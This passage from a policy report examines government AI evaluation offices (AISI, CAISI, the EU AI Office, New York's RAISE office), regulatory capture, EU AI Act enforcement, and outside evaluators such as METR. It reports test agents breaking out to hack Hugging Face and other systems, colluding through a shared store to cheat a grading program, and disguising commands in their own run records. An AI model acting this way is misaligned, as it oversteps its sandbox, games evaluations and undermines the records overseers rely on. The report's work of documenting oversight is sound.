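Five Democratic senators asked in August for an unclassified account of how the administration limits access to advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary. *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, in MeriTalk, reports that their letter warned that a "black-box" process could push customers towards Chinese models for fear of losing access to American ones without notice. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the US AI evaluation framework. Deana El-Mallawany, a lawyer there, told Marcus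 (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, that criteria known only to a few powerful officials and companies invite corruption and avoidable mistakes.

CAISI's choices about what to publish also weaken the argument about attackers. It reported on what open Chinese models could do, though anyone can run them without supervision. An attacker can use a closed American model only by stealing it or getting past the company's controls. A defender of the policy could reply that the American models are much more capable, so information about them is more valuable to an enemy. That is a good reason to publish less detail, but AISI has shown that an office can publish these models' scores without publishing the attacks.

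### AISI's publications and its private results

The AI Security Institute (AISI) names the American models it tests. In spring 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of its hardest set of hacking tasks on average, slightly more than Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today. AISI has also published an account of its own July incident and a free tool that helps testers decide when they have run a test enough times. It has become more open since May 2024, when its first published results used colour names to hide the identities of five models.

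The AI Security Institute (AISI) still withholds a good deal of information. It announced in early 2024 that it would publish only selected results and leave out proprietary and security-sensitive material. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends, drew on two years of testing. In July 2026, AISI cited results from internal tests of open models that it had run in 2025. AISI chooses which results to publish, and readers cannot tell whether the unpublished ones would change their conclusions.

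AISI is part of a government department, so ministers have the final say over what it publishes, even if officials settle most cases. It also has close links with security agencies. Transformer reported that AISI's interim director from September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Such links help AISI judge what would be dangerous to release, but they also make it easier for an agency to argue for withholding findings that the public doesn't yet know exist.

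No law protects the openness of either AISI or CAISI, and a British minister could end AISI's just as quietly. So far ministers have had reasons to like it, because publishing brings the institute attention abroad and supports their case for international standards.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. George Stigler gave the classic explanation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Companies work harder than the public to influence the regulator, because a favourable rule is worth a lot to each company but costs each member of the public little.

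*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, 2014) sets a demanding test for calling a policy captured. One should show that the policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry's own actions caused the move. Showing that a policy agrees with a company's position is not enough, because the company may be right.

On present evidence, the halt to CAISI's reports does not pass this test and is better evidence of political control. White House officials ordered it, and OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, had defended the office. OpenAI may have done so out of self-interest, since it could be more comfortable with a familiar tester that has no legal powers than with the National Security Agency (NSA) or a regulator. Nobody has publicly identified a finding that officials altered or toned down to please the industry.

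The most obvious way for companies to influence AISI is through voluntary access to their models. This has affected what AISI could test, though Anthropic apparently withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 at the White House's request. There is no comparable evidence that it has affected what AISI writes. AISI's report on its July incident gave separate counts of misbehaviour for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which a tester anxious to please either company could have left out. The risk remains, because a softened or abandoned report would be much harder to detect than a withheld model.

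Staff who move between companies and government are another risk, though research on other agencies has found mixed effects. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers who left the US financial regulator for private law firms had mostly enforced the rules more aggressively. The findings may differ because employers can value either leniency or a reputation for skill.

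AI testers could come under both pressures. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a tester may well be examining a future employer, but those companies also want to hire people who can find serious flaws. Nobody has shown that a former or future company employee softened a result at AISI, CAISI or the EU AI Office. The clearest consequence so far of someone moving between a company and one of these offices was political. Collin Burns seems to have lost the leadership of CAISI partly because he had worked at Anthropic.

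The newest risk to independence comes from company contributions, such as the model credits that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab. Google DeepMind will contribute expertise, according to Eastern Eye, which noted in October that the government had yet to give details of the lab's remit. The credits do not pay for AISI's evaluations, but the same ministers oversee both bodies and might hesitate over an AISI report that embarrassed a company if one of their main projects depended on its goodwill. No such case is known. The government could reduce the risk by publishing the terms of the credits, including whether a company can withdraw them.

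### Safeguards and their limits

A legal duty to publish is the most direct safeguard, because officials who want to withhold findings must then break the law or change it. The Pentagon's testing office shows how little such a duty can achieve. The law requires the office to post its annual reports to Congress online, but since 2026 readers have needed a Defense Department access card to see the collection. An order from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in May 2025 had already led to cuts of about 74% in the office's staff and nearly 80% in its budget. Two members of Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, wrote to demand an explanation, but their letter cannot force the department to restore public access.

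Medical research offers a broader test of duties to publish findings. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post results on a public register within a year. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that about 41% of the trials they checked met the deadline and 64% had reported at all. The government could fine late sponsors but had not done so. An AI office's duty to publish would similarly need a fixed deadline, someone able to enforce it, and a narrow exception for dangerous details.

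An independent board can take the decision to publish away from ministers. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts, must by law work transparently and has a legal right to the government information it needs. A similar law could protect AISI's reports from ministers, but it could not give AISI reliable access to unreleased American models. A board's independence also depends on its members' job security. The US National Transportation Safety Board is a natural model for CAISI because it investigates accidents and publishes its findings without regulating anyone, but President Trump dismissed its vice chair in May 2025.

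Audit offices can see records that the public cannot. The National Audit Office works for Parliament, chooses its own subjects and has legal rights to see departments' documents. The Government Accountability Office does similar work for Congress. Either could count how many evaluations an AI safety office had finished, how many it had published and who had stopped publication of the rest. But auditors usually investigate after the event and may be unable to publish what they learn about classified work. The National Audit Office is also not allowed to question the merits of a policy, so it could criticise a muddled decision to withhold reports more easily than a deliberate one.

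Freedom-of-information law lets anyone ask for documents, but both countries exempt much of what matters here, including security information and commercial secrets. Protect Democracy sued for the federal testing framework and in September 2026 received 132 pages from the White House science office, with nearly all the text blacked out. Marcus could learn little from them beyond the names of two officials involved. The non-profit then reached an agreement with the government on producing documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director still declined to hand over key documents in November.

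CAISI's informal reporting to the White House could make it even harder to obtain records through freedom of information requests. An American appeals court ruled in 1996 that the Freedom of Information Act does not cover the National Security Council, so requesters could not use it to get records of a decision made there. Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers AISI because it is part of a government department, but information supplied by GCHQ is exempt even if releasing it would serve the public interest.

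An office could also keep a public register of its evaluations without any new law. After a model's release, the register would list each test with the developer, the subject, the date, and either the result or the reason for withholding it. Outsiders could then see how many results were withheld without learning any attack methods. Ministers could still abolish the register, though people would notice if they did.

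### Signs that an office's findings are being muted

A sudden gap in an established series of reports can be a sign of interference, especially if the office is still testing. Reports can also omit details they used to include, as when CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models reportedly stopped covering censorship, or when named American models became an unnamed group. Archived copies of an office's website show pages that have since disappeared. These changes don't prove interference, because a small office may have run out of time, but legislators can ask about them.

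Which findings an office publishes matters as well as how many. If an office tests models from many countries but publishes only the weaknesses of foreign ones, either it has found none in domestic models or someone is choosing which findings to publish. The first explanation is unlikely for CAISI, which has agreements with American developers and has been credited with discovering flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

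AISI and CAISI test many of the same American models, so one office's reports can reveal findings that the other has not published. When AISI has already published a model's scores, security is a weak reason for CAISI to withhold its own.

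## Enforcing rules on AI companies

Of the three main offices, only the EU AI Office can make a company answer questions, hand over a model or pay a fine. It has had these powers since 2 August 2026. By early December it had publicly used only the mildest, the power to ask for information.

### The four steps

The European Commission formally holds the powers, and the AI Office does the work. The current wording is in the Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*.

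| Step | What the Commission can do | Conditions | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Demand documents and other information | It needs them to assess compliance | See the legal basis, purpose and deadline; ask for more time; answer through lawyers |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, with compulsory access | It has consulted the AI Board of member states, and either the information was insufficient or it is investigating a systemic risk | See the reasons and deadline; object to an outside expert's independence |
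| Measures (Article 93) | Require compliance or safety measures; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding |
| Fine (Article 101) | Fine the company | It finds an intentional or negligent breach | See the preliminary findings and the file; reply; go to court |

The Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company before any of the first three steps. The European Commission calls less formal compliance talks its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a page of answers for the public, and keeps the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

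Under Article 91, a company "shall supply" the information requested, so a request is effectively an order. The company is still responsible if its lawyers send a wrong or incomplete answer.

The Commission can demand much more access under Article 92 than AISI or CAISI has publicly obtained. Its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow it to ask for source code, the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves) and the computers that run the model. Testers may also inspect and change the model's state while it is running. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the testers are doing, which helps keep test questions secret.

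A small staff will probably cause the most delay in evaluation. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to reduce a systemic risk only if the Commission's own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A worrying report from AISI or the company could prompt an evaluation but not replace it. The Act does not set that condition for restricting or withdrawing a model, but a court would still expect good evidence for such a drastic step.

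The July rules also let the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, and even keep a model off the market, if there is an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage. This power may not survive a court challenge. The Act let the Commission write "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for evaluations and fines, and a company could argue that a power to block a product is neither. Meta and TikTok won a similar argument over their supervisory fees in 2025.

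### How large a fine can be

Article 101 limits a fine to 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit is:

0.03 × €50 billion = €1.5 billion

The €15 million figure matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €100 million could in principle lose 15% of it.

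Press reports sometimes give a maximum fine of 7%, but that applies to practices the Act prohibits, such as systems that manipulate people in harmful ways. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), an article for Lawfare, gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for companies that refuse information or access. For makers of general-purpose models, however, Article 101 sets the same 3% maximum for refusals and misleading answers as for other breaches. The 1% figure probably comes from Article 99, which, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq, covers providers of AI systems who mislead national authorities or certification bodies.

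A lower maximum fine for refusing to cooperate would reward companies for refusing. A company with a turnover of €50 billion and a serious breach to hide could refuse and risk a fine of €500 million instead of €1.5 billion. Under the actual text, refusing does not lower the maximum fine.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The company can see every document cited in the findings, with business secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full versions if they promise not to share them. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine the Commission imposes.

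The Commission generally has five years after the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information or other investigative step restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, excluding time spent in court. A short-staffed office is therefore unlikely to lose a case just by being slow, but the company may have replaced the model several times before the case ends.

### The first four months

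The AI Office's first big challenge came from accidents inside AI companies. On 9 July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, an agent used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. It then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently in search of information about the test. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* (in German) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the intrusion. Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems.

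Commission officials said on 31 July that they were already in talks with both companies, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Office sent its first formal requests that August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, since Mätzler's firm represents model providers and 29 August was a Saturday.

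Mätzler also reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. According to Mondaq, the AI Act follows this pattern for the AI systems that the Office supervises. Article 91, which covers models, does not distinguish simple requests from other requests, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request. The safer reading is therefore that a model provider must answer, though a company that refused could still argue that the title led it to believe replying was optional.

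The Office sent two sets of requests. One asked companies about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the Office's informal talks. Choosing these companies gave cooperative ones a visible advantage, which Christoph had argued for before the powers took effect.

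What happened in October is less clear. On 9 October dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026, in German) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the attacks. Hardwareluxx lists the same subjects as the August requests on safety, so the press may have been reporting those requests late. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* describes an October approach to the two companies about the incidents themselves.

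The November questions are better documented. During a visit to Lisbon, Virkkunen told journalists companies had answered the first requests and the Office was analysing the replies. It had since sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (in Portuguese). She said the companies reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

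*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a Commission spokesperson's summary of the questions. The Office asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security afterwards. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as December, although the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Several articles, including *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), had already called those requests an investigation, but the Commission had not yet formally opened proceedings or accused either company of a breach.

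### Thirty-six people and their caseload

Stan reported 36 people in unit A3, which oversees the riskiest models. They have to study the August replies, question OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, and prepare for possible proceedings against both, while continuing talks with other developers. A separate regulation and compliance unit of about 35 people probably handles most of the copyright and training-data requests, which would still mean almost one company per staff member.

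The staff cannot check everything the companies tell them. Suppose that all 36 people in A3 worked 220 days a year and did nothing except read the records of Anthropic's 140,000 test runs:

140,000 ÷ (36 × 220) = about 18 runs per person per day, for a year

Records of long agent runs can fill hundreds of pages, so the Office must rely on samples, automated searches and the company's own review. Three policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out this weakness in an open letter that Uuk describes. Because the most demanding duties depend on what providers say about themselves, they want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

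Two things reduce the Office's workload for now. Providers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. That lets the Office concentrate on newer models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that in August the Office also opened a tool for whistleblowers, a complaints tool for the public and a channel for companies that build products on other firms' models. Good tips can save investigators months, though staff also have to read the bad ones.

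Christoph reports that Pour Demain, one of the organisations behind the open letter, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That is a little over twice the 71 people in the two units when enforcement began. The 160 figure is a campaigner's estimate, but the November questions give it some support, because the Office was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for basic facts about incidents from months earlier.

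### Whether the Act covers accidents during testing

The companies' strongest defence may be that the Act does not apply to the July incidents. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that specialists therefore consider the Act inapplicable. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also cites legal experts who question how far the Commission's powers reach.

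Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) brought the dispute to wider notice in mid-October. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* (in Italian) quotes a Commission official as answering that the Commission would not apply the rules to the testing phase. The Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

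This reading fits the exemption's purpose. Legislators wanted to leave laboratories free to experiment, and an experiment that breaks into another company's computers is no longer confined to a laboratory. But the official's test is whether the model stayed contained, while the exemption depends on whether it is on the market. A company could reasonably complain that it had no way to know its duties would begin in the middle of an experiment.

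The answer may differ by model. Stan names OpenAI's flagship, Sol, as one of the two models that broke out. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU by then, it could hardly claim the model was still awaiting release, even though the test was internal. The exemption would protect an unreleased model much better.

The Commission must also show a connection with Europe. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, though it has many staff and users in the EU. This requirement may explain why the Office asked the companies in November where the EU had been affected. Without evidence of a connection, the official's own reading would not support a case.

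Timing could also be an obstacle to fines. The Hugging Face attack happened in July, before the power to fine took effect on 2 August, and Anthropic disclosed its three cases on 30 July. The companies' duties had applied since August 2025, but EU law generally forbids retroactive penalties. Either company could argue that the Commission can question it about these events but cannot fine it for them. The Commission could reply that any failure in the company's safety procedures continued after 2 August.

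The Commission could avoid much of this dispute by basing its case on those procedures. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the model's risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. Both companies signed the code of practice, which sets out how to meet those duties. For a model already on the market, the Commission could treat an incident as evidence that the company was failing in its duties, without having to claim that the incident itself was a breach.

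Even if the Commission's reading prevails, the Act will cover only some testing accidents. AISI had a similar accident in July, but it tests models without supplying them, so it would not have a provider's duties under the Act even if it were in the EU.

### The precedent of the Digital Services Act

The Commission has recently enforced another new technology law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission supervises those duties directly. The first platform it fined under the DSA was X, formerly Twitter.

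| Stage | DSA, the case against X | AI Act, OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Commission can enforce the rules | 25 August 2023 | 2 August 2026 |
| First formal request for information | 12 October 2023, after 48 days | Late August 2026, after about 22 days |
| Formal proceedings | 18 December 2023, after 115 days | Reportedly planned for December 2026 or January 2027, after four to six months |
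| Preliminary findings | 12 July 2024, after 322 days | None |
| First fine | 5 December 2025, after 833 days | None |

So far the AI Office has kept pace with the DSA team. It sent requests sooner, though it had already had a year of talks with providers before its powers began. If it opens proceedings in December or January, it will be at most about two months behind the DSA team's timetable. The DSA team also opened proceedings against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta within its first year. Christoph argues that these early cases led platforms to take the law more seriously, although none had yet produced a fine.

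The later stages took much longer. The Commission fined X €120 million almost two years after opening proceedings. The fine covered misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. The Commission was still investigating X's handling of illegal content. At the same pace, a case against OpenAI or Anthropic that opened in January 2027 would produce a fine around the end of 2028. X's violations were also easier to prove than a failure to control an AI agent, because anyone could look at the badges and search the archive, whereas the company holds most of the evidence about an AI model's behaviour.

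The Commission's DSA team was also larger, with more than 100 people by the end of 2024, and Christoph notes that it could draw on years of competition cases. The AI Office's two units had 71 people between them and more new technical questions to answer. But the Office has an advantage over Europe's data protection regulators because the Commission handles all of the Office's cases itself, whereas 27 national systems share the enforcement of the General Data Protection Regulation, often slowly.

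American politics affects both laws. Shortly after the X fine, the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA, from the country. Bloomberg expects proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to add to the tension, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms.

### New York's new office

New York has a much lighter arrangement. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025 and applies from 1 January 2027, after amendments agreed between state legislators and Governor Kathy Hochul. It covers large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours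 of determining that one has occurred.

The law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office can write detailed rules, collect the companies' reports and publish its own yearly report. It has no equivalent of Article 92, so it cannot compel a company to hand over a model for testing. The state's attorney general can sue a company that fails to report or makes false statements for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

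For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the EU's limit is roughly 600 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation. New York's penalties are also small by the department's own standards. In 2022 it fined Robinhood's cryptocurrency business $30 million for failures that included weak cybersecurity. A $1 million fine would barely affect a frontier developer's accounts, so the law depends more on companies' wish to avoid bad publicity, such as a public finding that they hid an accident.

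The law does not set the number of staff, and the office will probably be small, but its tasks are narrow. Only a handful of companies meet the revenue threshold, so a few specialists could read every safety plan and incident report. It will be harder for them to judge whether a report is complete, because they will not have access to the model.

New York's funding is more secure than CAISI's or the EU AI Office's. New York's office can charge large developers for its costs, much as the department already charges banks and insurers. Companies cannot avoid the charge by declining a voluntary test, and the office does not have to compete with other programmes for a yearly appropriation. But legislators or courts could end this funding. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and some members of Congress want to override them.

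A 72-hour reporting deadline could help with the problem Virkkunen described, since a regulator that hears of every incident within days does not have to reconstruct the list months later. But the clock starts only when a company determines that something has happened, so the deadline helps only if companies notice their own incidents. Anthropic found its three cases by searching old test runs after it learned of the attack on Hugging Face.

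### Can a small office enforce the rules?

A small office cannot watch every company closely. It can concentrate on a few important cases, borrow experts and settle cases through binding promises. All three methods save staff time, but each has a drawback.

Concentrating on a few cases works only if other companies fear being next. Suppose that a company with a turnover of €50 billion could save €50 million by neglecting its safety duties. If it expects the maximum fine of €1.5 billion, even a 3.4% chance of being fined means that neglect would lose money on average. If it expects a fine the size of X's, €120 million, the chance would have to exceed 42%. A small office can keep the number of cases low, but it then needs large fines or another serious penalty, such as loss of access to the European market, which may deter companies more than a fine.

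The choice of cases also affects what companies will disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their accidents and are now the first to face possible proceedings. Soares reports that Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, and Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen also mentioned Meta and independent testing organisations in a speech on such incidents. If the Office pursues only the two companies whose accidents drew the most attention, others may disclose less. The Office could reduce this risk by lowering fines for companies that disclose promptly and fully. Article 101 already requires the Commission to consider the gravity of a breach and any commitments the company has made.

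Outside experts could help most with evaluations. The Commission can appoint members of its 60-member scientific panel directly, or hire others from a standing list after an open call. But Christoph warns that few independent people are qualified to assess frontier models. The July rules require the Commission to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any model provider in the previous 12 months. This is a sensible way to prevent conflicts of interest, but the most experienced testers often work with the companies. METR, for example, has agreed to assess OpenAI's systems. The rules do not automatically exclude such experts, though the company under evaluation may object.

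Borrowed experts also leave much of the work to the Office's own staff, who must decide what to test, check that the experts can protect a company's weights and code, and turn technical findings into evidence that will hold up in court. An office with too few of its own engineers might not notice when an expert's test was badly designed. Experts are therefore better used to add depth to a case than to replace permanent staff.

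Binding commitments are the quickest of the three methods. In April 2024 the Commission opened DSA proceedings over a TikTok feature that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok promised to withdraw the feature from the EU permanently, and the Commission made the promise binding 105 days after opening the case. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission do something similar when a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk. For example, OpenAI or Anthropic could promise to cut off a model's internet access during dangerous tests and let outsiders verify this.

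A promise to run tests safely is harder to check than a promise to withdraw one feature, because it requires years of inspection. A settlement would also leave the dispute over testing unresolved, because the Commission would drop the case without a court ruling on the Act's reach. The AI Act does not clearly let the Commission fine a company simply for breaking a commitment. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a measure the Commission requested, which may or may not include a promise the company volunteered. The July rules let the Commission reopen proceedings if a company breaks its commitments, but it might then have to build the case again.

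These methods could be enough for a few frontier developers and a small number of serious incidents, provided the Office carries out at least one full evaluation itself. Without that, companies have little reason to believe it can check their answers, and the Commission cannot require them to reduce a systemic risk. Routine checks on every provider would need many more people.

Outsiders can judge the Office's progress by what happens after it makes a request. Unanswered requests that bring no penalty, repeated deadline extensions and proceedings that stay open for years without preliminary findings would all suggest that the Office lacks either staff or political backing. A low number of fines would be weaker evidence, since a fine may be unnecessary when a company fixes a problem during talks. The Commission could help outsiders tell weak enforcement from successful talks by publishing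 how many evaluations it has begun under Article 92 and what each company has promised to change.

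## How government offices compare with company, academic and non-profit teams

Companies do most of the testing of the frontier models they build, while AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office do only a small part. Non-profits and university groups do some as well. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices, which raised the question of what government testers should still do. The table compares the usual position of each kind of team, though individual teams differ.

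| | Government offices | Company safety teams | Non-profit evaluators | University teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Unreleased models by agreement; the European Commission can demand access | All of the company's models, including those in training | Whatever each company grants, from test accounts to a desk in its offices | Mostly models already on the market |
| Computing power | Enough for some long tests, with more at AISI than at CAISI | The most, but product teams want it too | Largely free credits from companies | Small grants and shared university machines |
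| Pay | Below industry | Highest | Sometimes above public pay scales | Lowest for doctoral students, who do much of the work |
| Freedom to publish | Political superiors decide | Managers decide | Free to give conclusions, but companies can often remove evidence | Wide |
| Knowledge of threats | Secret intelligence on weapons and hackers | Records of what users and agents do | How models deceive people or escape control | Specialist subjects such as biology or persuasion |
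| Independence from the developer | No financial tie, but AISI and CAISI need its goodwill | None | Partial, because the developer controls access | High, unless the developer funds the work |
| Authority | The Commission can order changes; AISI and CAISI can only advise | Managers can delay or change a release | None | None |

### Company safety teams

A company's safety team can affect a model directly, because its own managers decide whether to release the model. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a small trial in which people tried to plan how to obtain a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed the stricter safeguards in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on risk. It therefore released Opus 4 with filters against help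 with such weapons and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. Neither AISI nor CAISI could have ordered those measures.

Anthropic also wrote the threshold and decided whether the model had reached it. METR, an outside organization, examined a later decision of this kind in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers what Anthropic wrote in August about models that help to build their successors. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could publish its disagreement but could not make Anthropic change its assessment.

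Only Anthropic held the records of its old test runs, so no outside team could have started the search that revealed Anthropic's three break-ins. The company then disclosed the cases and brought in METR to investigate them, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Members of a company's safety team also work for the company they are meant to question. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account, and outsiders cannot check it without seeing what the three disclosed. A civil servant at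 AISI can also lose their job for leaking, but AISI earns nothing from the models it tests.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The best-documented case of a non-profit examining an accident inside an AI company is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 records of individual runs and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged.

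OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a hacking test that mistakenly included some impossible tasks. It meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. They worked together on ways to cheat the program that marked the test, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the main purpose was to learn how the marking program worked, not to steal the answers.

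Some agents also tried to alter the records of their own runs. In about 7% of the records METR checked, an agent had disguised at least one command, always on a small scale. AISI and the EU AI Office rely on records like these to judge what an agent did, so an evaluator may need a second copy that the agent cannot access.

OpenAI set the limits of METR's investigation. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and left out earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to its own systems and its plans to prevent a repeat. METR could therefore explain much of what had happened but could not judge whether OpenAI's remedies would work. The attorney general of California has since sued OpenAI and alleges 80 incidents of lost control, according to IT Pro. METR investigated only one of these alleged incidents, and no court has tested the number.

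METR also had little time. OpenAI first invited the team for two days. It invited them back twice in August, after they had raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it. Even so, the team had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, later wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

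OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's public report. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. METR said that, apart from the gaps it marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

METR had no right to be there, and OpenAI could have ended its access after the first two days. METR admitted that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future accidents, and that this affected how it drafted and edited its report and which cuts it agreed to, though it stood by its conclusions. AISI also depends on companies' goodwill, but it has not published a comparable statement about its own drafting.

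METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but some give it free use of their models. *Featured Research*, a page on METR's website, lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided access and free use. METR used about $400,000 of OpenAI credits for the Hugging Face investigation. That is 4% of CAISI's yearly appropriation, and more than half of the roughly $680,000 a year for computing that the Institute for Progress's cost model would allow an office of 22 people. A non-profit without free credits could not have afforded this investigation, and CAISI would have struggled to pay for many like it.

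### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much deeper access to Anthropic that autumn than AISI did, but it could publish less of what it saw. Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They interviewed staff and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. In September, during those 11 weeks, AISI could not get access even to the finished Mythos 5.1.

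Results published on 5 November showed that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (likely range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive. That estimate came from interviews and informal polls, and people are poor judges of their own productivity, so the index is better evidence.

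According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic did not limit METR's main conclusions about risk, but it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the cuts and published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up too, but he accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

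McCandlish's reason is serious, but it leaves readers to trust METR's judgement on a question of great public importance. METR acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Government officials who are used to handling secrets could read the same evidence and report whether they reached the same conclusion, without publishing any more of it. No such review has become public.

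### University groups and AISI's research grants

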